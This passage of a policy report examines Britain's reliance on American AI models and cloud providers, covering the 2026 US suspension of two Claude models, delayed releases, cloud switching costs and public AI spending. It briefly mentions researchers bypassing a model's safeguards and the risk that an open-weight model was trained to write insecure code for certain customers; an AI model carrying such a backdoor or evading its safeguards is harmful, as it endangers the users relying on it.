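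The MPs also doubted that Palantir was indispensable, saying other companies could supply the same kind of software. If so, the NHS depends on Palantir less than the government depends on the few companies that can offer a frontier model. The platform's defenders say it helps hospitals treat more patients, so a replacement would have to do at least as well to justify the disruption.

For public technology in general, the committee wants "a period of over-correction", according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. Departments would have to reopen contracts to competition instead of renewing them, and use open-source standards, in the hope that British cloud companies could win some of the work. "Over-correction" implies that some departments would pass over the cheapest or most convenient supplier for a time so that they had more suppliers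 to choose from later.

Onwurah goes further in *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*, writing that without domestic capability Britain "can never become a sovereign digital state". GDS's experience supports her up to a point, because its own engineers gave it choices that a department without engineers would not have had. It also shows that domestic capability can grow considerably without reducing the use of American models at all.

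The government appears to know little about some of its own exposure. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that DSIT had made no central assessment of what the US CLOUD Act meant for government data, according to the House of Lords Library. He said each public body had a duty to protect the personal data it sends abroad. That leaves hundreds of organisations to work out the Act's effects themselves. Many use the same three cloud companies, so they would probably have to repeat the same legal work.

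*Rewiring the state* also took up Turobov's idea of reserving some public AI purchases for British firms. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026), the share would apply to spending outside defence, and the firms would have to be both owned and based in Britain. Such a rule might not change whose AI the public uses, because a British company could win the reserved work, build an assistant much like GOV.UK Chat and run it on the same American model. To prevent that, the government would have to ask each bidder which models and clouds its product relies on, information that is also missing from the business statistics.

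## How access to foreign AI can be restricted

Britain's heavy use of foreign AI is a risk partly because access can be withdrawn. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Access ended within hours and returned in less than three weeks. The American government also delayed an OpenAI launch, and later asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's safety testers. British organisations can also lose a service without a government order if a supplier changes its plans, runs out of money or has a technical fault.

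### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which are the training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to Project Glasswing, a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive cyber security work.

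The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Washington time (10.21 pm in Britain) on Friday 12 June. The US government cited national security and told the company to suspend access for any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The Commerce Department issued the order under its power to control exports. Anthropic would need a licence to release either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, the University of Surrey explains. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under the order's terms, a British engineer in San Francisco lost access to Fable 5, but an American living in Leeds did not. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends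 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The legal basis is open to doubt. Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers over the internet, but the model stays on the supplier's computers, so arguably nobody has exported it. Export specialists raised this problem with Reuters, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode did not settle whether such use counts as an export.

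Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did this because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, none of which proves nationality. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one piece of software may pass on requests from hundreds of employees of different nationalities.

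Anthropic's other models stayed available, the most capable being Claude Opus 4.8. Many customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. But Greenberg Traurig warned that some companies had software that automatically switched to the latest model, or got access to Fable 5 through another supplier's product. Those companies might not have known they were using it until something stopped working.

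### The American government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The Trump administration feared that hostile actors could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyber attacks. It acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of those safeguards. Anthropic said the letter it received gave no details of the concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

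Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow, and that less capable models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It added that no developer can yet make perfect safeguards, so applying this standard to every company would stop almost all new launches. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process with clear rules and technical evidence.

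The company had a strong financial reason to play down the problem, since it had filed confidentially to go public that same month. But its technical case had some outside support. More than 80 cyber security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, which they said made it harder to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre later agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

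Anthropic had earlier described its first Mythos model as too dangerous to release widely. Peter Girnus, a cyber security researcher, argued that when a company talks about its product as a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Some observers suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to prevent their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britain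 from using American models.

The US government's motive matters to British customers. If it was worried about security, they should expect similar trouble whenever a much stronger model appears. If it was punishing Anthropic, they could lose access because of a dispute that doesn't involve Britain. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes the security explanation more likely, because OpenAI had no similar dispute with the administration.

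### How access came back

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, The Next Web reported. Trump lifted the restriction for everyone, as insiders had expected, instead of exempting particular countries.

The US government restored access to American organisations first. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies based in the United States, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after about eighteen days offline. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited a little longer, because Anthropic promised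 only to restore access through those companies as quickly as possible. Any such delay would matter in Britain because GDS gets its Claude models through Amazon's cloud.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also rejects more harmless programming requests, so Fable 5 was slightly less useful when it returned. Anthropic also promised the American government expanded early access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for official research. Foreign customers got no promise of notice before another suspension.

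Mythos 5 took much longer to reach some foreign partners. The EU's cyber security agency began testing it only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### What British users lost

There is little evidence that the June suspension did serious harm in Britain. The Next Web wrote that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had found their tools disabled without warning, but it named none of them and gave no source. British customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days. A hospital needs far longer to test new software and connect it to patient records, so few British hospitals, if any, could have relied on the model for care. Programmers and analysts, who can adopt a model the day it is released, probably lost more.

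Narayan, the AI minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence because the armed forces use the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security. He was describing a possible loss, and The Next Web did not report that any military system had stopped working.

GOV.UK Chat also runs on Claude, but the order did not affect the older Claude models. The order could have interrupted GOV.UK Chat only if GDS had moved the service to Fable 5 within three days of the launch.

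In the weeks before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards. Its British staff then lost access to the model along with everyone else.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, responsible for cyber security and for science policy, had asked OpenAI to limit its unreleased model GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 was similar in ability to Mythos, and that officials wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to the request but told employees this was "not our preferred long term model" for future releases.

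About twenty partners received GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The Commerce Department cleared it on 8 July after further tests, and OpenAI released it to the public the next day, according to The Digital Sovereignty Brief (2026), a British newsletter.

British customers didn't lose a tool they were already using. They waited thirteen days for the new model and got it on the same day as most Americans. The delay could have mattered to a British cyber security company competing with one of the chosen partners, but most businesses could carry on with GPT-5.5. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited both episodes as reasons to doubt Britain's allies, though the OpenAI case is much weaker evidence because Washington treated most of its own citizens the same way.

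The delay is worrying mainly because it overlapped with the loss of Fable 5. From 26 to 30 June, a British company that wanted an equally strong American replacement could not use GPT-5.6 either.

OpenAI was responding to a request, whereas Anthropic had received a legal order. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a company that has seen a rival refuse a request and then receive an order has good reason to agree. According to Bove, Politico had reported that Anthropic resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

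American officials then built a more permanent system. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the government would have to approve the organisations that get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber security models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government would share its method for evaluating advanced models only with the companies taking part. A British hospital or bank therefore can't judge in advance which new models are likely to be delayed.

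### Keeping new models from the AI Security Institute

Good evidence supports IPPR's statement that Washington asked companies to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute, but the request no longer seems to apply.

The institute relies on companies voluntarily letting it test their models before release. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received the model, and that this was the first time anyone had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain its decision at the time.

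On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that a senior American official defended the policy to Politico and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. There is little reason to doubt the request, given that officials from both governments support the account.

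The American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". By this account, Britain would still get the models, but later. However, a tester who receives a model after its launch cannot warn the developer before the public starts using it.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had strong relationships with all the leading developers (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. The request covered access for testers, not sales to Britain, so British customers could have ended up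 using models that their government had not examined in advance.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request within weeks, after lobbying by Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Reuters repeated the report but got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). IPPR's report, published a month later, is still correct that the request was made, but the institute's loss of early access was probably brief.

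Narayan's success contrasts with Starmer's failure in June. Washington gave up little by letting a small group of British experts test the models, and American companies gained free advice. Exempting every British user would have meant trusting a whole country with a model that Washington had just declared a security risk.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law could require developers to let the institute test a model before they sell it in Britain. If the US government forbade a developer to share its model with the institute, the ban and the British law would together keep the model off the British market.

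### Losing a service without a government order

Suppliers can also withhold models voluntarily. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. British customers keep the models they have but must wait for the next ones, as they did for GPT-5.6. The American government did not order this pause, so its guarantee of access would not have prevented it.

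A supplier could also run out of money. In their University of Surrey white paper, Woodward and Rogoyski point out that some frontier laboratories depend on huge investment. If investors lost patience, a laboratory might close, raise its prices sharply or drop its less profitable products, for British and American customers alike.

A cloud provider's service can continue even if the company fails financially. Six Degrees, a British cloud company with customers in health care, finance and government, belonged to an American private equity firm. On 29 June, administrators took charge of one of the group's companies and sold its trading businesses to the London-based Claranet, according to The Digital Sovereignty Brief. A buyer has good reason to maintain service for paying customers, but UKCloud's collapse in 2022 shows that such a rescue isn't guaranteed.

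Technical faults usually end sooner, because the supplier loses money until it fixes them, but they can affect far more services. The American order removed two new models and left the older ones running, whereas customers of a failed cloud provider may lose every model they run there, along with their databases and websites. The Google Cloud outage that UKAI cited in October 2026 was an accidental failure of this kind. A year earlier, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted British services, including those of Lloyds Bank and the tax authority, HMRC.

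### American demands for data

American authorities can also use the CLOUD Act to demand data that British customers have given to an American company. They need a warrant or other legal order, which the company can challenge in court. Since 2022, Britain and the United States have had a data-sharing agreement that American investigators cannot use to target people in Britain, but the investigators can still use other legal powers.

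Customers who only store files in the cloud can protect them fairly well by encrypting them and keeping the key, so that the provider has nothing readable to hand over. This rarely works with AI, because a model normally needs the unencrypted text to summarise a document or answer questions about it.

The risk grows the longer a company keeps what its users type. Anthropic introduced a rule to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. The purpose is sensible, but the rule also means that a British law firm's questions about a client could remain subject to an American legal order for a month.

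Fear of such a demand can limit how Britain uses foreign AI, even if no one ever makes one. A hospital might refuse to put patient records into a model that would otherwise save its doctors hours of work.

The Digital Sovereignty Brief reported that in July GDS published a list of what Britain needs from the cloud industry, including at least two full-service cloud regions under British jurisdiction. A second region would help if the first failed, but it probably wouldn't protect against an American warrant if an American company ran both.

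### Whether a future restriction would do more harm

The June order showed that Washington can withdraw a frontier model from an ally at a few hours' notice and refuse a request for an exemption. It is weaker evidence that Washington would shut down British services. The suspension lasted eighteen days, covered two models that were three days old, and applied to foreigners in general. A government trying to hurt Britain would have chosen older models that businesses already depended on.

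Washington also faced pressure to end the suspension, which took Fable 5 away from Americans, cost one of the country's most valuable companies business, and angered some of the president's supporters. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly warned against departing from a policy that favoured innovation. British users benefited from this opposition because they had lost the same product.

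They might not benefit next time. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider checking the nationality of people who use advanced AI. If Anthropic could do this reliably, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. The order would then harm the United States much less, and Washington could keep it in place for longer. In an early example of this split, American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June while foreign partners waited. Mythos 5.1 then went only to American organisations at first.

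Older models stayed available, but this is also limited comfort. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, so a model that is new in June may be part of ordinary office software by the following spring. The government decided which models to name in its order and could have included Opus 4.8.

Even a short suspension could stop a critical service. Cloud companies commonly promise 99.9 per cent availability, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. An eighteen-day suspension would last about 49 times as long. Suppose a hospital uses a model to help read 200 scans a day, and its staff can read only 150 without it. After eighteen days, it would have a backlog of 900 scans. If staff could clear an extra 20 a day once access returned, catching up would take another 45 days, and some patients would wait too long for a cancer diagnosis. A replacement tested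 in advance would prevent most of this disruption.

Cyber security may be the most exposed field, because attackers could continue after defenders lost access to their AI models. The June letter pointed out that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, was still freely available while the American ones were not. Butcher reported that the British government now plans to use frontier AI to protect Whitehall departments from attack. A British organisation that lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could go back to the tools it had used the week before, but an eighteen-day cutoff would be much harder for a department that had rebuilt its defences around an American model.

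## How hard it is to switch suppliers

A cutoff does less harm to customers who can move to another supplier quickly. A capable team can replace the model behind an application in days or weeks, but changing cloud provider can take months or years. Very few customers could change the chips, because somebody else chooses them.

### Changing the model

An application sends the model each question along with a prompt (standing instructions on how to answer) and any documents it has looked up. Developers can often send all this to a different model by changing a few lines of code, and some products do it for them. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) describes a gateway that routes requests to models from several companies, though customers who use it rely a little more on Amazon.

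Most of the work comes after a team switches to a new model. Developers write prompts by trial and error to suit one model, so an instruction that kept the old model's answers short might make the new one leave out a deadline. The new model may also format its answers differently, which can break software that reads them. The team then has to test the new model's accuracy on questions whose answers it knows. If the model gets 90 per cent of 200 questions right, its true rate could be anywhere from about 86 to 94 per cent. Halving that margin of error takes 800 questions, and someone who knows the subject has to approve every answer.

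An organisation switching suppliers has to test the new model's safety separately, because models differ in what they refuse to do and in how easily a hostile user can get them to ignore their instructions. If it has trained the old supplier's model further on its own examples, it can keep the examples but usually not the resulting model, so it has to repeat the training on the new one.

GDS could choose when to move GOV.UK Chat from OpenAI to Anthropic, but a team that loses its model on a Friday night has to rush the same tests or skip some of them.

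### Leaving a cloud provider

Changing cloud provider is harder because the provider stores the customer's data and runs its programs. The customer has to copy the data out, and the old provider may charge an egress fee for each gigabyte. The customer must also rewrite any software that relies on the old provider's own databases, security settings or monitoring tools.

Removing the fee for moving data out of a cloud might not persuade many customers to leave, because adapting their systems could cost much more. As an invented example, suppose a hospital trust keeps 500 terabytes of scans in one cloud. Moving them at 6p a gigabyte would cost £30,000. Employing eight engineers at £80,000 each for a year to adapt the trust's systems would cost another £640,000.

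The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, investigated the cloud market for nearly two years and concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that competition was not working well. Less than 1 per cent of customers switch provider each year. Large customers are more likely to use several providers, but they still tend to spend most of their money with one.

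Customers may stay with a provider because they are satisfied, so a low switching rate doesn't prove lock-in. Customers told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation of these services. But the CMA also found that Microsoft and Amazon had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, and competition would normally reduce such returns. Egress fees most affect smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. Technical obstacles include incompatible features, delays when data travels between clouds, and staff who know only one provider's tools.

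Microsoft's software licences also make leaving its cloud more expensive. Many businesses depend on products such as Windows Server and SQL Server, a database system. The CMA found that Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for these products than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. A business that moved its database to Amazon could therefore pay more for the same software.

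The Open Rights Group says Britain overpays for cloud services by £500 million a year. That figure also comes from this investigation, but the CMA offered it only as an illustration. It is roughly what customers would overpay on 2024 spending of £10.5 billion if prices were 5 per cent too high, which the CMA did not find to be the case.

### What the CMA has done since 2025

The investigation recommended that the CMA's board prioritise looking into whether Microsoft and Amazon should be given "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. The board decided in March 2026 not to open those investigations and relied on voluntary steps instead, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

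Microsoft and Amazon agreed to waive egress fees for customers who leave, even if they move only one service. Customers now have 180 days to finish moving, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. The companies also agreed to charge no more than cost when customers regularly move data between clouds, and to link their data centres directly to those of rivals. In the hospital example, the waiver would save £30,000 but leave the £640,000 bill for engineers. The CMA expects AI coding tools to reduce this engineering work "at least to a degree", which could eventually help customers more than free transfers.

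In October the CMA concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had made switching easier but needed to do more, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amazon's link to Microsoft's cloud was due in the summer but was still in public preview, a trial stage, when Amazon updated its account on 15 October.

The CMA now wants customers to be able to manage logins and permissions across several clouds, and to move whole systems more easily. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) says the regulator began asking developers in November how they use access controls and Kubernetes, open-source software that helps the same program run on different clouds. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and could still open a full cloud investigation.

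Mark Boost, the chief executive of Civo, a smaller competitor, doubted that voluntary arrangements would have a real effect, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. The CMA had found no material progress on Microsoft's licensing.

The CMA is examining licensing in a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software, which it opened in May. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that field. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. The CMA would first examine how Microsoft licenses software to rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Stanciuc reported that Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says its products are open.

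Adshead (2026) reports in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* that the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group whose members include Google, put the annual cost to the public sector at £60 million. That is about 3 per cent of what public bodies spend on Microsoft licences.

These measures mostly help customers move between American companies. The CMA says it is not its job to decide British policy on technology sovereignty or to sponsor domestic suppliers. Easier switching would give a British cloud company a better chance of winning customers, but only if it offered services they wanted.

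### Moving to different chips

Most organisations that use AI leave the choice of chips to the company that runs the model, which has to adapt its software to each chip design. Nvidia has spent almost two decades developing CUDA, a set of programming tools for its chips, and much AI software relies on it. A model moved to another company's chips may run slowly until engineers rewrite the code that does the heaviest calculations.

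Large developers can switch between chip suppliers. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. But all three companies are American, so moving between them gives little protection against an American export control. A data centre that switches also has to wait for new chips, and may need different cooling and networks to use them.

The CMA found in 2025 that few cloud customers rented this kind of computing power directly, and that most of those who did were AI developers. A council would notice a chip shortage mainly through higher prices or a supplier refusing more work.

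### Open-weight models as a fallback

If a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody abroad can shut it off, and patients' details can stay inside the hospital. But the hospital still relies on the developer for better versions, and on foreign chip companies when it needs to replace its machines or add more. It also has to provide the safety filters and monitoring that a supplier would otherwise provide.

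The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 3 December 2026. Some British departments would probably refuse to use it. Running the model on disconnected machines stops it from sending data to China, but testers cannot rule out that someone trained it to misbehave in rare circumstances, for example by writing insecure code for a particular customer.

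Amazon released Ergo, an American alternative, on 1 December. Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

If the saving applies to every attempt, Ergo's percentage saving per completed task is slightly smaller. Suppose an attempt costs 10p with Ergo and £1 with Opus 5.5. A hundred attempts with Ergo would cost £10 and complete 65 tasks, at about 15p per completed task. A hundred with Opus 5.5 would cost £100 and complete 85, at about £1.18. Ergo therefore costs about 13 per cent as much per completed task.

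That sum leaves out the cost of failure, and of the machines, electricity and engineers that a customer needs to run Ergo itself. Ergo fails 20 more tasks in every hundred, so its £90 saving disappears if fixing each of those failures takes a person more than six minutes, which costs £4.50 at £45 an hour. Someone also has to find the failures, and a wrong answer that nobody notices may cost far more. The results come from Amazon's own test of its own product. They also concern programming, so they are weak evidence about answering questions on council tax. During a cutoff, however, the customer would be comparing Ergo with having no model at all.

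The French company Mistral offers a third source. It released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The model has about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A customer with copies of Kimi, Ergo and Mistral Large 4 would have models from three countries and would come closer to passing Hermann Hauser's test.

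But a model of that size needs expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the model would nearly fill a server with eight of them. Engineers can compress it to about half the size, usually with some loss of quality. Many simple services could use a much smaller model on a single chip.

### The Cloud Challenge Book

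The British government has started asking cloud companies for services that would survive a disruption. The Government Digital Service and its partners set out what they want in the *Cloud Challenge Book 2026*, published on 7 July 2026. It invites proposals from industry and sets no budget or deadline.

GDS wants customers who must stay under UK jurisdiction to have at least two fully featured cloud regions. A region is a group of data centres that a provider runs as one unit. Amazon has only one UK region, in London, although it added a fourth availability zone, or separate site, there in 2026. Microsoft has regions around London and Cardiff, but the Cardiff one offers fewer services. Oracle has two for government customers, in London and Newport, though the CMA found that its overall range of services was narrower than the three largest providers'.

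The book also calls for cloud systems that keep working "with minimal degradation when global connectivity is limited". This may be harder to provide than a second region. A data centre in London can depend on a login system or control software in the United States, so a cut cable, technical fault or deliberate shutdown could stop it even if all its own machines still worked. According to the Digital Sovereignty Brief, the largest providers' British facilities would struggle to meet either request.

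Moving government services to such systems would take years. Government Digital Service reports that 60 per cent of the government's digital services have moved to the cloud, after 13 years of trying, and that 28 per cent of its systems are outdated, including some already in the cloud. The book warns of a shortage of skilled people to do the work.

GDS's commercial requests also conflict with each other. It wants public bodies to combine their demand and adopt centrally agreed services by default, but also to avoid locking themselves in or shutting out British suppliers. Combining demand would get better prices, but the companies best able to serve the whole public sector are the ones it already relies on.

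### Sovereign clouds from American companies

American companies already sell "sovereign cloud" products, which vary widely in how well they protect against a cutoff. The simplest keep a customer's data in one country on the provider's ordinary cloud. Amazon says its British customers can spread their work across its four London zones without any of it leaving Britain. This helps if one site catches fire, but Amazon still runs all four.

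Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, is more independent. Amazon runs it through German companies with staff in the EU, and designed it to keep running without a connection to the rest of its cloud. But Amazon still owns those companies, and a British customer would rely on data centres under German law.

In France, local companies run the American software. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud, and the Thales subsidiary S3NS offers Google's. A French operator can refuse an American instruction to turn off its machines, but it still needs the software updates that Killock is worried about. Without them, the service would probably keep running at first but become less secure over time.

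A customer can go further and run a provider's software on its own premises with no outside connection. Microsoft and Google sell such systems, and the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google in 2025 that includes one. This arrangement gives the best protection against a remote shut-off and makes it much harder for American authorities to obtain data through the supplier. The customer has to maintain the machines, install updates by hand and perhaps wait longer for new models, which is reasonable for military secrets but excessive for routine services such as bin collection.

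### A council assistant that must run for three weeks

A council can prepare a modest fallback for its enquiry assistant. Suppose the assistant must run for three weeks without its usual American model, slightly longer than Anthropic's eighteen-day suspension. It receives 600 enquiries a day and resolves 80 per cent of them, leaving 120 for staff. Staff spend six minutes on each, or 12 hours a day in total.

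A smaller open-weight model might resolve only 65 per cent of enquiries, leaving 210 a day for staff. Answering them would take 21 hours, so the council would need about two extra people on the telephones. With no assistant at all, staff would answer all 600, which would take 60 hours a day and require about eight extra people. Even a noticeably worse model would therefore save the council a lot of work, provided it passed unanswered questions to staff and did not invent replies.

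The council would need to prepare the following before a cutoff:

| What must be ready | Who must know how to use it |
|---|---|
| A downloaded model, with a licence that allows this use | The engineer who runs it, and a deputy |
| Enough computing power outside the usual supplier's control | The head of IT and the hosting company |
| A setting that sends questions to the fallback model | Two members of the web team |
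| Prompts written for that model, with 800 test questions and approved answers | The web team, with staff from housing, waste and benefits |
| A copy of the council's web pages and a search index that works without the usual supplier | The web editor and a developer |
| Approved safety and data protection checks | The data protection officer and the service manager |
| A rule for when to switch, and a telephone rota | The duty manager and the contact centre |

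The search index is easy to overlook. Many assistants find the right web page with a second AI model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. If the same American company supplies that model, the fallback may write fluent answers but be unable to find the bin dates. To prevent this, the council would have to rebuild the index with a different model beforehand.

Several councils could share the computers to save money. This works well if one council has a fault, but a cutoff would affect all of them at once. The councils would therefore need enough shared capacity for everyone, or an agreement about which enquiries to answer first.

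The council should also rehearse the switch, perhaps by sending a few enquiries to the fallback every week and running the whole service on it for a day every three months. Staff would find out whether the passwords still worked and whether the engineer who set it up had left. They would also need to retest the usual model before switching back. The supplier may have changed the model's safeguards in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the assistant could then refuse questions it used to answer.

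## What British public spending on AI has achieved

A council's fallback would cost very little compared with what ministers have announced for AI. The main commitments of 2026 total about £2.3 billion, counting each once. The government had probably paid out only a small part of that by early December. Most of the money is meant to help British companies grow or to guard against misuse of AI, and little of it would keep a service running if an American model became unavailable.

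### The main commitments

| Announced | Commitment | Amount | Purpose | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Sovereign AI Fund | £500m, plus £60m in October | Shares in young AI companies, with computing time, grants and visas | Stakes in several companies, including Callosum, OLIX and Fractile |
| June 2026 | AI Hardware Plan | £1.1bn | Chip design, skills and a supercomputer | £146.8m of chip contracts, plus smaller programmes |
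| June 2026 | National AI supercomputer (part of the Hardware Plan) | £750m | Computing for researchers, start-ups and public services | Due to open in 2030 |
| 2025 | Edinburgh supercomputer (outside the plan) | £750m | Climate models and other simulations | Still awaiting a tender in June |
| August 2026 | Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £100m | Trials of start-ups' products in public services | First four competitions launched |
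| October 2026 | Budget package | Over £700m | Mostly security | Too recent for much spending |

Ministers announced some of this money more than once. In November 2025 BusinessCloud reported that the venture capitalist James Wise would chair a Sovereign AI Unit with almost £500 million. The UK government announced the £500 million fund again in March 2026 and launched it on 16 April.

The smaller figures in the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) are parts of the larger ones. The plan allots £750 million to the national AI supercomputer, including £400 million for specialised chips. Of that £400 million, £150 million is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet on sale if it meets an agreed specification. Ministers had already promised £100 million of that commitment in the autumn 2025 Budget, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).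 Keir Starmer announced the £400 million a few hours before the full plan came out. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) described the plan as building on his pledge, so a reader could easily have counted the £400 million twice.

The rest of the plan is £120 million for innovation, £80 million for skills, £18 million for secure hardware and up to £150 million from the British Business Bank for a venture fund. With the supercomputer, these come to £1.118 billion, so the £1.1 billion total doesn't include the Sovereign AI Fund, although the plan mentions it. All five parts seem to be public money, since the state owns the bank, but ministers describe the total as public and private investment.

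The "£1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan" is almost certainly the Hardware Plan. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* used that phrase after Andy Burnham became prime minister, and the plan it describes has the same £750 million for a supercomputer and chips. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* makes clear that this money is separate from the £750 million for Edinburgh. The £400 million for chips is also separate from the £400 million that Kendall said the Ministry of Defence had set aside for British innovation.

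At least part of the new supercomputer's cost probably comes from the £2 billion that Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, gave to AI in the 2025 Spending Review, though it is unclear how much. Highways Magazine reported that this money would cover a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the group of public supercomputers open to researchers and start-ups, and the new supercomputer will join that group.

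### What the Budget confirmed

The government also announced John Healey's AI package twice. The Treasury announced most of it on 24 October, and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put that version at more than £600 million. Koopman reported that the Budget on 28 October confirmed more than £700 million, which includes most or all of the earlier sum. One new item was £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that act outside their controls.

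About two-thirds of the package, £479 million, goes to security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. The total also includes the new unit and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools. The Sovereign AI Fund received £60 million.

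### What the government has bought so far

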